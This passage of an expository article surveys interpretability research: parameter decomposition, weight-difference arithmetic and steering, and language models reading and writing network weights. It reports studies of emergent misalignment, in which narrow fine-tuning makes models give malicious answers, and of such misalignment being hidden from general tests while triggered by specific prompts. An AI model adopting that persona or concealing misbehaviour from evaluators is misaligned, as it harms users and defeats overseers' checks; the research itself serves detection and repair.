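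| Parts compared | Average similarity of best matches |
|---|---|
| VPD read vectors | 0.52 |
| VPD write vectors | 0.48 |
| Whole VPD pieces | 0.28 |
| Single-layer transcoders, usual training | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, usual training | 0.61 |
| Single-layer transcoders, trained on final output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained on final output | 0.35 |

VPD's pieces are much more alike across runs than they would be by chance, since whole pieces have a similarity score of only 0.01 before training. Still, a typical piece has no close counterpart in another run. Transcoders with the usual training are more consistent, but that doesn't prove they are accurate, because a method can make the same mistake every time.

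Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that there may be many equally faithful ways to divide the same weights. In the 2×2 example, if both pieces matter on every input, the data give no reason to prefer A and B to C and D. A commenter on *Interpreting language model parameters*, a post announcing the method, similarly argues that VPD would have trouble separating several circuits in one layer if a language model used all of them on every token.

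The statement "piece 2359 handles emoticons" therefore describes one decomposition of the model. A prediction such as "removing this direction from the weights will change 'her' to 'his'" is more useful, because anyone can test it on the original model. Repeating the pronoun and emoticon experiments with pieces from another run would show whether the new pieces lead to the same predictions. If they did, it would matter less that they looked different.

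#### Settings and data

The decomposition can also depend on the method and its settings. APD and SPD both decomposed the toy model that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons. In the matrix from the neurons to the output, APD found about 100 components, roughly one per function, while SPD found 50 pieces that always act together and so amount to a single mechanism.

Bushnaq and colleagues think that SPD's answer was right and that APD's was wrong because of a poor choice of k. But SPD also split this matrix into roughly one piece per function when they set its importance penalty too high. They could recognise the better answer because it reproduced the toy model more cleanly and agreed with theory. The better answer is harder to recognise in a language model. VPD has at least six settings that usually need adjusting for a new model, and the importance penalty is among the most sensitive.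 Setting it too high makes the pieces reproduce the model badly, while setting it too low leaves too many pieces active at once.

Decomposing the weights does not by itself solve the problem of untested inputs, because VPD learns both the pieces and their importances from data. The pieces and the small leftover always add up to the full weights, so nothing is lost. But if a computation never affects the output on the texts used, the loss does not favour giving it a piece of its own. A hidden trigger like those in the radiotherapy networks could therefore stay mixed in with other computations, and the helper network might not mark it as important when it became active.

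#### Cost and scale

VPD takes a lot of computation even for a small model. Judging by its settings, the helper network has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. VPD used about 13 billion training tokens, compared with 52 billion for the original model. Training computation grows roughly with the number of weights times the number of tokens, so training the helper alone took about twice as much computation as training the original model. The repeated runs to test removals add to this.

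In the audio version from LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), the announcement nevertheless calls the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". According to the paper, though, larger models will probably reveal new problems. GPT-OSS-20B, which navigated text grids in the goal-directedness experiments, has about 300 times as many weights as the small model studied here.

An agent also makes many decisions in a row, and each may depend on a long history. The researchers needed 150 pieces to partly account for one pronoun in a five-word sentence, and they did not try to explain all 150. Predicting an agent's behaviour would require combining many such accounts, and they are unsure whether the current decomposition is robust enough for that.

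The paper proposes some narrower uses that might take less compute, such as decomposing a model only for a particular kind of text. Another is to decompose only the difference between the weights before and after fine-tuning, which could show what the fine-tuning changed.

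## Steering a language model by adding and subtracting fine-tuning changes

A weight difference is a model's weights after fine-tuning minus its weights before, so it contains everything that the fine-tuning changed. Researchers can add a weight difference to a model to introduce a behaviour, subtract it to remove one, or add several together to combine their effects, all without first splitting the differences into parts.

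### Fine-tuning and adapters

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model, so the difference between the fine-tuned and original weights takes up as much space as the model itself. *LoRA* (2021) introduced a more compact method, low-rank adaptation, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains an adapter for each chosen weight matrix. Each adapter consists of two thin matrices whose product is added to the original matrix.

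For a matrix with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, a rank-one adapter is a column of 1,000 numbers and a row of 1,000 numbers. Multiplying every number in the column by every number in the row gives a full matrix of changes, so training adjusts 2,000 numbers in place of 1,000,000. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the general formula:

adapter weights = rank × (inputs + outputs)

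The adapter has 64,000 weights at rank 32. Low-rank adaptation can reduce the number of trained weights by a factor of 10,000 for GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights.

A rank-one adapter has the same form as the pieces in parameter decomposition. Suppose its read vector is (1, −1) and its write vector is (2, 1). The input (3, 1) has a dot product of 2 with the read vector, so the adapter adds 2 × (2, 1) = (4, 2) to the layer's output. For the input (1, 1), the dot product is 0 and the adapter adds nothing. Everything the adapter adds lies along one direction, which makes it convenient to study.

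### Narrow training with broad effects

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on 6,000 ordinary coding requests, answered with insecure code and no mention of the security flaws. When asked questions unrelated to code, the models then sometimes gave malicious answers, ranging from misogyny to a wish to destroy humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026), the rate was about 20% for GPT-4o, 50% for GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model. Another language model scores each answer, which counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excludes gibberish. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect in reasoning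 models after reinforcement learning.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced the effect with three other datasets: bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that nine rank-one adapters were enough to misalign Qwen2.5-14B, and that the model's answers remained coherent more than 99% of the time. The researchers computed a "misalignment direction" from the difference between average activations. Adding it to the original chat model made up to 50% of answers misaligned, and ablating it removed the misalignment. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) notes that models trained on different datasets learned nearly the same direction.

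#### Rank and training data

Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure code with adapters of different ranks. The share of misaligned answers fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64, and was 0.1% with full fine-tuning. These figures come from single runs, but over four further runs the average was 3.4% for rank-32 adapters and 0.3% for full fine-tuning.

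One possible explanation is that a small adapter has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so it strengthens a general tendency to misbehave that the model already has. The evidence does not isolate the effect of rank, because the rank-64 adapters also fitted the training data better than the rank-1 adapters. In models with 7 and 14 billion weights, the rate of misaligned answers stayed low at every rank. Full fine-tuning does not always prevent the problem either. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made 22% of answers misaligned, compared with 25% for a rank-32 adapter.

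Soligo and colleagues later proposed a related explanation, that models learn broad misbehaviour more easily than narrow misbehaviour. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to search for models that misbehaved only narrowly. They found no strong case in which a model fitted the training data equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere.

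#### How much the models share

Drake and Eberstadt measured the cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) between misalignment directions from four datasets, after correcting for activations varying more in some directions than others. The similarity was 0.27 between insecure code and bad medical advice, and between 0.03 and 0.12 for the other five pairs. Directions from repeated runs on insecure code had similarities of 0.75 to 0.84 with each other. The correction reduced the similarity between financial and sports advice from 0.57 to 0.04. The directions overlap, but the evidence for a single universal direction is weak.

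The models may still use some of the same parts. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, ranked the attention heads in three adapted versions of Qwen2.5-3B by how much they contributed to misalignment. Three heads ranked in the top five in all three versions. The researchers then replaced the output of each version's top five heads with the original model's output.

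| Training data | Misaligned answers before | After replacing five heads |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% |

Replacing random heads in the same layers had less effect, so the selected heads matter. But replacing the selected heads left most of the medical model's misalignment in place, so other parts of the model must contribute too.

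### Arithmetic with weight differences

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, showed that weight differences can be useful outside the training run that produced them. They call a weight difference a task vector and apply it with a chosen strength:

new weights = original weights + strength × weight difference

A strength of 1 gives the fine-tuned model, and a negative strength moves the weights the opposite way. To make GPT-2 Large less toxic, for example, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned it on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting weight change from the original weights. The table shows what share of 1,000 texts written by each model were toxic, and each model's perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower means better prediction).

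| Model | Toxic texts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Toxic weight difference subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Random weight change of the same size | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |

The random change had no effect, so the result depends on the direction of the change. On both measures, subtraction also did better than fine-tuning on polite examples.

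Adding the weight differences from separately fine-tuned models can combine their skills in one model. When Ilharco and colleagues added the differences from two image classification tasks, the combined model kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of the two specialised models. A model combining all eight tasks kept 91.2%.

They also combined weight changes by analogy to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative without labelled Yelp examples. They started with a model trained on labelled Amazon reviews, added the changes from training on unlabelled Yelp text, and subtracted the changes from training on unlabelled Amazon text. In a medium-sized model, this raised accuracy from 92.3% to 93.0%, compared with 93.4% for training on labelled Yelp reviews.

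### Isolating a trait with two opposite fine-tunings

The weight changes from a single fine-tuning contain more than the intended trait. For example, fine-tuning on toxic comments also teaches a model to write in the style and length of internet comments. To remove such side effects, Fierro and Roger (2025) proposed contrastive weight steering in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*. This method fine-tunes a model once to teach a trait and separately to teach its opposite, then subtracts one set of weight changes from the other.

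Suppose a model has only three weights and we want to reduce sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong. We fine-tune one copy on short, flattering answers and another on short, frank answers to the same questions.

| Step | Weights or change |
|---|---|
| Original model | (1.0, 2.0, 3.0) |
| Fine-tuned on flattering answers | (1.4, 2.5, 3.0) |
| Fine-tuned on frank answers | (1.4, 1.7, 3.2) |
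| Frank minus flattering | (0, −0.8, 0.2) |
| Original plus 0.5 × that difference | (1.0, 1.6, 3.1) |

Both fine-tunings raised the first weight by 0.4, perhaps because both taught short answers, so this change cancels in the contrastive method. Subtracting only half of the flattering model's weight difference would have given (0.8, 1.75, 3.0), which also moves the first weight away from short answers. The contrastive method with a strength of −0.5 gives (1.0, 2.4, 2.9) and should make the model more sycophantic.

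The subtraction cancels unrelated changes only to the extent that the two datasets match in everything but frankness. If the frank answers were also longer, the subtraction would keep the difference in length, and the edited model would become wordier as well as franker.

### How weight edits compare with activation steering

A steering vector adds the same change to the activations for every input, while the effect of a weight change depends on the input, as the corridor policy showed. *First-Order Steering* (Kunda, Kurz and colleagues, 2026) converts weight differences into steering vectors by averaging their estimated effects over many inputs. The rank-one adapter described earlier adds (4, 2) for one input and nothing for the other, so the average is (2, 1). Adding (2, 1) every time gives the first input only half the adapter's effect and the second an effect it should not have. Even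 so, the paper's converted vectors controlled both single and combined behaviours more accurately than existing activation-steering methods.

Activation steering after a transformer block can also make changes that updating the block's last weights cannot, because those weights affect only what the block adds to the residual stream, while steering shifts the whole sum. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) reports that training both together worked better than training either alone.

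#### A test on refusals

Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-ΔΘ*, compared two ways to make six chat models refuse harmful requests more often. For both, they fine-tuned one copy of each model to refuse and another to comply, subtracted the second copy's weights from the first's, and added a scaled version of the difference to the original model. One version changed all the matrices that carry the neurons' output, while the other, C-ΔΘ, changed only the channels in those matrices that seemed most responsible for refusing, which hold less than 5% of the model's weights.

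The table shows the results for requests about crime. Conditional steering adds the vector only when a classifier flags the request.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: harmful refused | Llama-3.1-8B: harmless refused | Gemma-3-4B: harmful refused | Gemma-3-4B: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.2% | 1.2% | 34.8% | 0.4% |
| Activation steering | 84.6% | 25.0% | 90.2% | 68.0% |
| Conditional activation steering | 81.8% | 1.8% | 78.4% | 19.4% |
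| Contrastive weight steering | 86.0% | 15.4% | 83.0% | 3.0% |
| C-ΔΘ | 83.6% | 2.6% | 90.8% | 2.8% |

Weight edits caused far fewer needless refusals than plain activation steering. Part of this advantage may come from the set-up, because the activation method used one general refusal vector while the weight edits used a separate weight difference for each kind of harm. Kasliwal and colleagues also chose the strength of C-ΔΘ for each model and category, subject to a limit on refusals of harmless requests. On Llama, conditional activation steering did about as well as C-ΔΘ. All the results come from single training runs.

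The edits also worked on new prompts. On WildJailbreak, a collection of requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards, Llama's refusal rate rose from 32% to between 53% and 92%, depending on the edit. The edits affected other topics too. After the crime edit, Llama refused 90% of harmful health requests in another test, up from 50%. The edit therefore did not isolate crime, though this wider effect is welcome if the aim is general caution.

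Steering mostly caused only small losses in capability. Scores on a broad knowledge test stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the original, and scores on school maths within 2.5. Scores on following precise instructions fell more, from 73.9% to 65.4% in the worst case.

### Combining and scaling differences

Two weight differences that work separately can interfere when added together. Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, measured this by comparing a combined model with a prediction that assumes no interference:

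expected score = score with A + score with B − original score

If a word's original score is 1.0, and it becomes 3.0 with the code difference and 0.5 with the safety difference, the expected score with both is 2.5. Zhu and colleagues convert the scores to probabilities, measure how far the combined model is from the prediction, and divide that by how far the combined model is from the original model.

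In Qwen2.5-1.5B, this ratio was 6 percentage points higher for code plus safety than for code plus maths on coding prompts, but only 0.1 points higher on maths prompts. The gap also depended on the prompt's format. On a public set of coding prompts, it was 6.9 points, but it fell to 0.3 when the researchers put the same prompts into the template used in fine-tuning. A companion study attributes this fall to the ratio's denominator: the interference remained but was small relative to the total change. In an unfamiliar chat template, the gap was 12.5 points. Tests of whether the generated code worked did not reliably show the gap. A developer who tests a combined model only in its training format could therefore miss interference that appears in other uses.

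Kasliwal and colleagues combined refusal edits for sexual and health-related requests in Gemma-3-4B. Refusals of harmful sexual requests fell from 88.2% with the single edit to 82.2%, and refusals of harmful health requests fell from 53.0% to 39.6%. Needless refusals also fell, from about 6% to 1.6%, so the combined model was less cautious overall.

Scaling a weight change too much causes a different problem, because weight arithmetic assumes that doubling a change roughly doubles its effect, which is true only for small changes. Kunda and colleagues show that the upper limit on the error grows with the square of the strength. If a strength of 1 has an intended effect of 1 and an error of at most 0.1, a strength of 5 has an intended effect of 5 and an error of up to 2.5. Researchers therefore try several strengths and check the model's other abilities at each one. Kasliwal and colleagues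 tried strengths from 0.1 to 3.

### Changing a behaviour without finding its cause

A weight edit, like steering, can succeed without revealing how the model normally produces the behaviour. Kasliwal and colleagues also applied their method to the channels that seemed least relevant to refusing. In Llama, this worked much less well than editing the most relevant channels. In Gemma, it still raised refusals of crime requests from 34.8% to 79.8%, compared with 90.8% for the most relevant channels. Fine-tuning can teach a model to refuse through channels it barely used for refusing before.

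An edit can also change more than intended. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) tested an activation vector meant to reduce sycophancy and found that it also made the model agree less with true statements, even though the model's activations distinguished deferring to a user from agreeing with a fact. The same check would be useful for weight edits. Noël, in *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, traced sycophancy to a single weight matrix in ten of eleven open models. Weakening the matrix's strongest direction reduced sycophantic choices, and strengthening it increased them. Kasliwal and colleagues consider it an open question whether their method would work on sycophancy, which is harder than refusal to recognise from wording.

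*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) studies emergent misalignment in a version of Llama-3.3-70B that gave misaligned answers 40.7% of the time after training on risky financial advice. Steering it with an honesty vector raised its score on an honesty test well above the original model's, but 20.8% to 24.2% of its answers were still misaligned. Honesty and misalignment are evidently not opposite ends of one scale in this model. Subtracting all the weight changes from fine-tuning would restore the original model exactly, but would also remove anything useful the model had learned from them.

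Drake and Eberstadt found that a direction can cause misalignment without being necessary for it. They built a misalignment vector from the original chat model, without using any misaligned fine-tuned model. Adding it made several models misaligned, but ablating it from a misaligned medical model did not reduce the misalignment. They ablated it in the last layer, which may have been too late to prevent the behaviour. Ablating the medical model's own misalignment direction reduced the share of misaligned answers from 21% to 10%, while ablating a random direction left it at about 22%.

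Removing the misalignment direction from a finished model can reduce misbehaviour, but steering away from that direction during training can increase misbehaviour. Drake and Eberstadt repeatedly pushed the activations away from the direction while fully fine-tuning models on bad medical advice. The finished models were more misaligned than models trained without steering, with the rate rising from 19% to 28% in the model with 32 billion weights and from 24% to 50% in the one with 7 billion. Pushing in random directions did not raise the rate. Drake and Eberstadt think training compensated for the push by moving the weights further towards misalignment.

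### Weight differences as a warning

If misaligned models change in a recognisable way, their weight differences might reveal the problem before anyone sees a bad answer. Drake and Eberstadt tested this by measuring how much of each weight difference pointed along their misalignment direction, on a scale where a random direction would score 1.

| Training method | Insecure code | Secure code |
|---|---|---|
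| Rank-32 adapter | 3.68 | 1.71 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.43 | 1.45 |

The adapters trained on insecure code were the only ones that stood out or produced much misalignment. But a score of 3.68 is a small signal. The model's residual stream has 5,120 dimensions, so a random direction captures on average 1/5,120 of the squared size of a weight difference, and 3.68 times that is only 0.07%.

The misalignment direction also came from models that had already misbehaved after fine-tuning on insecure code. A developer checking a new dataset would not have a misaligned model to build it from. When the direction was built from the original chat model instead, every score was between 1.04 and 1.49, so the scores no longer gave a warning. The comparison covered only code, so it doesn't show whether the score would detect the misalignment that full fine-tuning on medical advice produces.

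Such a warning would be most valuable when ordinary tests fail to detect misbehaviour. *Knowingly Wrong* describes work by Dubiński and colleagues (2026) in which mixing harmless examples into the training data, or fine-tuning on harmless data afterwards, hid emergent misalignment from general tests. The models still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the harmful training data. A tester who did not know what those data contained would be unlikely to find such a prompt, but the weight difference would still contain the change that caused the behaviour.

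## Language models that read and write game-playing networks

A weight difference contains whatever change caused a behaviour, but someone still has to interpret it. Language models can do some of this work, as one did when repairing the radiotherapy networks. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) introduced the term "weight-space programming" in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. It refers to a general-purpose language model reading or writing a network's weights directly, without a training algorithm.

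They worked with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. In three of their experiments on small networks, Astra had to answer in a single reply without tools, so it could not run code or the network. It named the games that four networks had learned, repaired a policy for driving a car, and wrote a network that plays Breakout.

### Naming the game

Takehi and colleagues used PPO to train four policies on 10 by 10 grid versions of Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway. Each policy has 17,253 weights, and 16,000 of them connect the inputs to the first hidden layer. The prompt listed every weight and labelled the five inputs for each cell: agent, moving object, reward target, obstacle and previous frame. Astra got all four games right, counting Frogger, a similar road-crossing game, as a correct answer for Freeway. It identified Breakout with 99% confidence.

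Four answers are a small sample. In a three-day project at the Alan Turing Institute, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues repeated the test three times per game (*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, 2026). Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each named the game correctly in all 12 trials. When the researchers shuffled the weights within each matrix, both models' accuracy fell to chance.

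The shuffled-weights control shows that the answers depend on how the weights are arranged. They can't come from the prompt alone or from the summary statistics described earlier, because shuffling changes neither.

Smaller models are less reliable. *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* (Willison, 2026) reports that this open-weight model correctly named Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout, taking about an hour for each. Goworek and colleagues tested Qwen 33 times per game and found that it was right 38% of the time, compared with 15% for shuffled weights. Stated confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another open-weight model, answered "Pac-Man" for seven of eight shuffled game networks, with a median confidence of 80%.

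### A map of where objects appear

Training leaves a visible pattern in the first layer. Each update changes a weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, so a weight whose input is always zero keeps its small starting value. In Breakout, the paddle stays in the bottom row, so the "agent" inputs for all other rows are always zero, and only the "agent" weights for the bottom row grow.

Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, showed that three lines of Python reveal this pattern. For each input, the code measures the overall size of the 32 weights that leave it:

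size = √(w₁² + w₂² + … + w₃₂²)

If each input had only two weights, an input that training used might have weights of 0.3 and −0.4, giving a size of 0.5, while an unused input might have weights of 0.03 and −0.04, giving a size of 0.05. In a heatmap of the grid, the sizes for the agent form a row for Breakout's paddle, a column for Pong's, the maze's corridors for Pac-Man and a vertical band for Freeway's chicken. Goedecke thinks most people could name at least three of the games from these pictures, which would make Astra's achievement doing the arithmetic without a calculator. One reader disagreed that most people could name that many.

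The heatmap shows where objects appeared during training. It is much less informative about what the agent does when it meets them, partly because squaring removes the sign of each weight. In the corridor policy, swapping the output weights makes the agent walk away from the door but leaves the first layer, and therefore any heatmap of it, unchanged.

### What Astra missed in three new games

To test whether Astra reads more than the layout, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games that were not in the original experiment. In one of them, Whac-A-Mole, moles pop up briefly in nine fixed holes. The agent has to walk to a mole and whack it by choosing "no-op", an action that normally does nothing. Bad moles end the game.

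Given the weights and the original prompt, Astra found the nine holes in their three-by-three arrangement, recognised that some could hold something dangerous, and named the game in all three runs. It read the layout from this particular network. An earlier version of the network, trained for 10 million steps instead of a billion, used only six of the holes, and Astra found exactly those six and called the game a treasure hunt.

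But Astra concluded that the agent collects a mole by stepping on it. "No-op" has the lowest bias of all the actions, and Astra took this to mean that the agent avoids it. A low bias keeps an action's score down until some input raises it, which would also suit an action that earns reward only when there is a mole to hit. To tell the two explanations apart, one has to follow the weights from the hole inputs through both hidden layers to the score for "no-op". Anyone relying on Astra's account would correctly predict where the agent goes, but not that it stops there to hit the mole.

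In the second game, the agent is an asteroid falling towards a spaceship that fires at it. Astra described the agent almost correctly, as descending past moving hazards to a moving target on the bottom row. It also correctly reported that "up" has the same effect as doing nothing. It called the game Frogger every time and never mentioned that the ship fires the hazards. This omission is less serious because that fact may not be in the weights, since a policy can dodge bullets without representing where they come from.

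The third game gave the best evidence of reasoning beyond the layout. The agent is confined to the middle row, and "up" and "down" fire shots at targets above and below. In one run of three, Astra noted that these actions had strong, specialised weights even though the agent never left its row, and inferred with 64% confidence that they were for shooting. In the other two runs, it described the targets as things to catch.

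### Repairing a stuck car

Takehi and colleagues also gave Astra a PPO policy that drives a simulated car. The car has to back up before it can jump over a strip, and the policy failed in all 256 test episodes. Maier (2026) reports in *Weight-Space Programming*, a review of the experiments, that Astra changed 3.5% of the weights in one edit, after which the policy succeeded in all 1,024 test episodes.

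The result is clear, but it comes from one edit to one policy. *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading* (Honnibal, 2026) reports that Astra also had some behavioural evidence, because it received a recording of one failed episode along with the policy's 172,000 weights.

An edit of about 6,000 weights might correct the fault in the learned computation or add a new rule that overrides that computation. The policy could succeed on the same task either way, so the repair does not show how well Astra understood the original policy. Running the edited policy on other car levels would show whether it kept its old skills.

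### Writing a Breakout network

In the writing experiment, Astra received the rules and source code of three games from MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games, and had to supply all 20,486 weights of a network. Its Breakout network averaged 517 points. Takehi and colleagues also trained a network of the same design with PPO for 500 million steps, and it scored 25. In the replication, three new Breakout networks scored 514, 550 and 307.

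The PPO score is a weak baseline. Goworek and colleagues note that another team reported 679 for a tuned PPO on MinAtar Breakout, though the two teams may have scored the game differently. After 500 million steps, even the original PPO networks beat Astra's at the other two games, by 55 to 53 in Asterix and 89 to 53 in Seaquest. The experiment shows that Astra can write a good Breakout network, but not that writing weights works better than training them.

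Astra did not copy a network it had seen before. Goworek and colleagues asked it for networks for two versions of Breakout they had invented, one mirrored and one upside down. These networks averaged 515 points on both versions, while the network written for ordinary Breakout scored 0.5 and 0.0.

Maier noted that the original experiment lacked a comparison with ordinary code. Goworek and colleagues added one by asking each model to write a Python program that plays the same game.

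| Model | Released | Breakout score of its program | Breakout score of its networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 79 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 580 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 626 | 112 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 696 | 457 |

Each program score comes from a single run. Claude Opus 5.5 ran out of output before writing any weights in two of its three network attempts, and its network score counts those two as zero. Its one finished network scored 336. Every model scored higher when it wrote a program than when it wrote a network. Claude Opus 5 could already write a strong strategy as a program in July but could not express it as weights, so the new ability in September was translating a program into a network.

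### A program stored as weights

Only 815 of the 20,486 weights in Astra's Breakout network are nonzero, and only 6 of the 32 units in its first layer do anything. Two of these units track which way the ball is moving, and the other four predict the column where it will land after bouncing off the walls. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column, and nothing in the network depends on the bricks.

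A simplified network shows how weights can store such a plan. The game presents the ball's position as zeros and ones, with a separate input for each cell, so exactly one of these inputs is 1 at any time. Suppose the ball is in column 7, five rows above the paddle and moving diagonally to the right, and the columns run from 0 to 9. It will pass through columns 8, 9, 8 and 7 and land in column 6. If the weight from that cell to a "landing column" unit is 6, the unit outputs the right answer without any calculation during play. A second set of weights holds the landing columns for balls moving left. The next layer then compares the landing column with the paddle's position:

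right = max(0, 1,000 × (landing column − paddle column))

left = max(0, 1,000 × (paddle column − landing column))

With the paddle in column 5, "right" scores 1,000 and "left" scores 0, so the softmax makes the move to the right practically certain. With a multiplier of 0.08, the probability would be only 52%. The weights into the second layer of Astra's network are similarly large, in the hundreds and up to 1,000, so the units there act as on/off switches. In a PPO-trained Breakout network that Goworek and colleagues examined, nearly all the weights were non-zero and their median size was 0.08.

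Goworek and colleagues then asked Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to translate the network back into Python. This time the models could analyse the weights with code, but they were told not to run the network or simulate the game. Both models' Python programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states the researchers tested.

A capable model might have written a good Breakout program without reading the weights. The researchers therefore had the same two models translate weaker networks, which scored 336, 14 and 1. These translations also matched the networks in every state, including their mistakes. For networks of this kind, reading the weights gave exact predictions of behaviour.

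Such networks differ greatly from the trained policies whose behaviour people usually need to predict. A PPO policy, for example, has no design to recover, and far more of its weights affect its behaviour.

### Tasks without a short program

Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a network that recognises handwritten digits, because few people could write down rules for doing this. Astra could not see any images. Its three networks averaged 49.6% accuracy on 10,000 test images, where guessing would give 10%. A template method, which compares each image with the average image of each digit, reached 82.0%, and a trained network of the same design as Astra's reached 96.7%.

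The comparison is uneven because both alternatives learned from 60,000 images. But Astra's results are consistent with it writing explicit rules. All three networks first detect features such as strokes and loops, then match them against several hand-designed versions of each digit. They recognised 74% to 86% of zeros and ones, but at most 23% of nines.

Writing a network is also harder when the game needs more than a simple rule. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, 2026) tested nine language models on 20 unpublished puzzle games. The models read each game's source code but not its test levels, and could revise their networks after seeing how the networks did on practice levels. With a fixed design of about 57,000 weights, the best model's networks solved 56% of episodes on new levels. Python programs written by the four strongest models solved 97% to 100%.

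When those four models could also choose the network's design, they solved 68% to 90%. Like the Breakout network, the resulting networks were programs in network form. Lehmann found that 93% of their weights were exactly zero and 90% of the rest were small integers or powers of two.

One reason to write a program as a network would be to improve it later by training. In Lehmann's fixed design, however, a single PPO update or random noise of the same size removed most of a written network's success. The written networks are extremely sharp solutions and would have to be much flatter to serve as starting points for ordinary reinforcement learning.

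### Familiar datasets and known methods

Takehi and colleagues describe reading and writing weights as "native" to language models. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) tested weight reading on image classifiers of about 125,000 weights. In this test, Claude Opus 5.5 had no tools, and the prompt did not name the classes.

The model correctly calculated from stored averages that one network had been trained for about three updates; Ahmed had stopped its training after three. It also identified classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with 90% and 92% confidence, partly because the weights into the vehicle outputs had a different pattern of signs from those into the animal outputs.

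Ahmed then moved the four vehicle outputs to new positions. The model still found from the weights which four outputs belonged together, but it named them from its memory of CIFAR-10's usual order, so it misidentified every pair of classes it interpreted. It also answered CIFAR-10 for three networks that classify fast food, and gave it as its best guess for shuffled weights. It mistook a 99.57% accurate satellite image classifier for a classifier of animal photographs.

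The games gave the model better clues because their inputs had labels and fixed positions on a board, whereas an image classifier's inputs are just red, green and blue pixels. Ahmed's results come mostly from single runs with a model other than Astra, so they don't refute the game experiments, but they suggest that a correct name can be partly a lucky match between a network and something familiar, as when Astra called the asteroid game Frogger.

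"Native" also covers several procedures. As Honnibal points out, Astra worked from the raw weights without tools only in the experiments on small networks. In those on language models, it wrote Python programs to analyse the models. One task was to find the attention heads that copy earlier text in three small language models. Astra found exactly the right heads in all three by multiplying weight matrices. The prompt did not mention this technique, but human researchers had already published it.

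Astra's most publicised result was an edit that stopped a small Qwen model from looping, and for this it could also run the model. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this edit is a special case of activation steering. These experiments are best described as Astra carrying out known interpretability methods without a person choosing them, which does not require a new kind of insight into weights. It could still be very useful, because many of the analyses in earlier sections took researchers a lot of repetitive work.

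### Benchmarks for reading, writing and repair

*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tests language models on 42 tasks involving networks with 2,000 to 7 billion weights. The language models can analyse the weights with code but have strict limits on running the networks. Before each test, the benchmark reorders or rotates the network's hidden dimensions without changing its function, so a language model cannot rely on memorised positions.

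The score rewards improvement and penalises side effects:

score = gain × e^(−2.23 × damage) × (1 − 0.1 × edit size) × (1 − 0.1 × computation)

Gain is the share of the possible improvement that the model achieved, and damage is the loss in other abilities. The last two terms measure how much of the allowed editing and computation the model used. A repair with a gain of 0.8 and damage of 0.1 that uses all of both allowances scores 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.52.

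| Kind of task | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Reading weights | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Writing networks from scratch | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Repairing networks | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Recognising impossible edits | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Compressing networks without data | 0.21 | 0.22 |

GPT-6.1 Sol attempted only 9 of the 13 repair tasks, and each model tried a task only once or twice. The scores are also lower limits, because a run that broke the access rules, or seemed to, counts as zero until a person reviews it. Despite these limitations, the gap between reading and repair is large. A score of about 0.5 on impossible edits is no better than guessing, so the models could not tell from the weights whether the network had a blocked ability or had never learned it.

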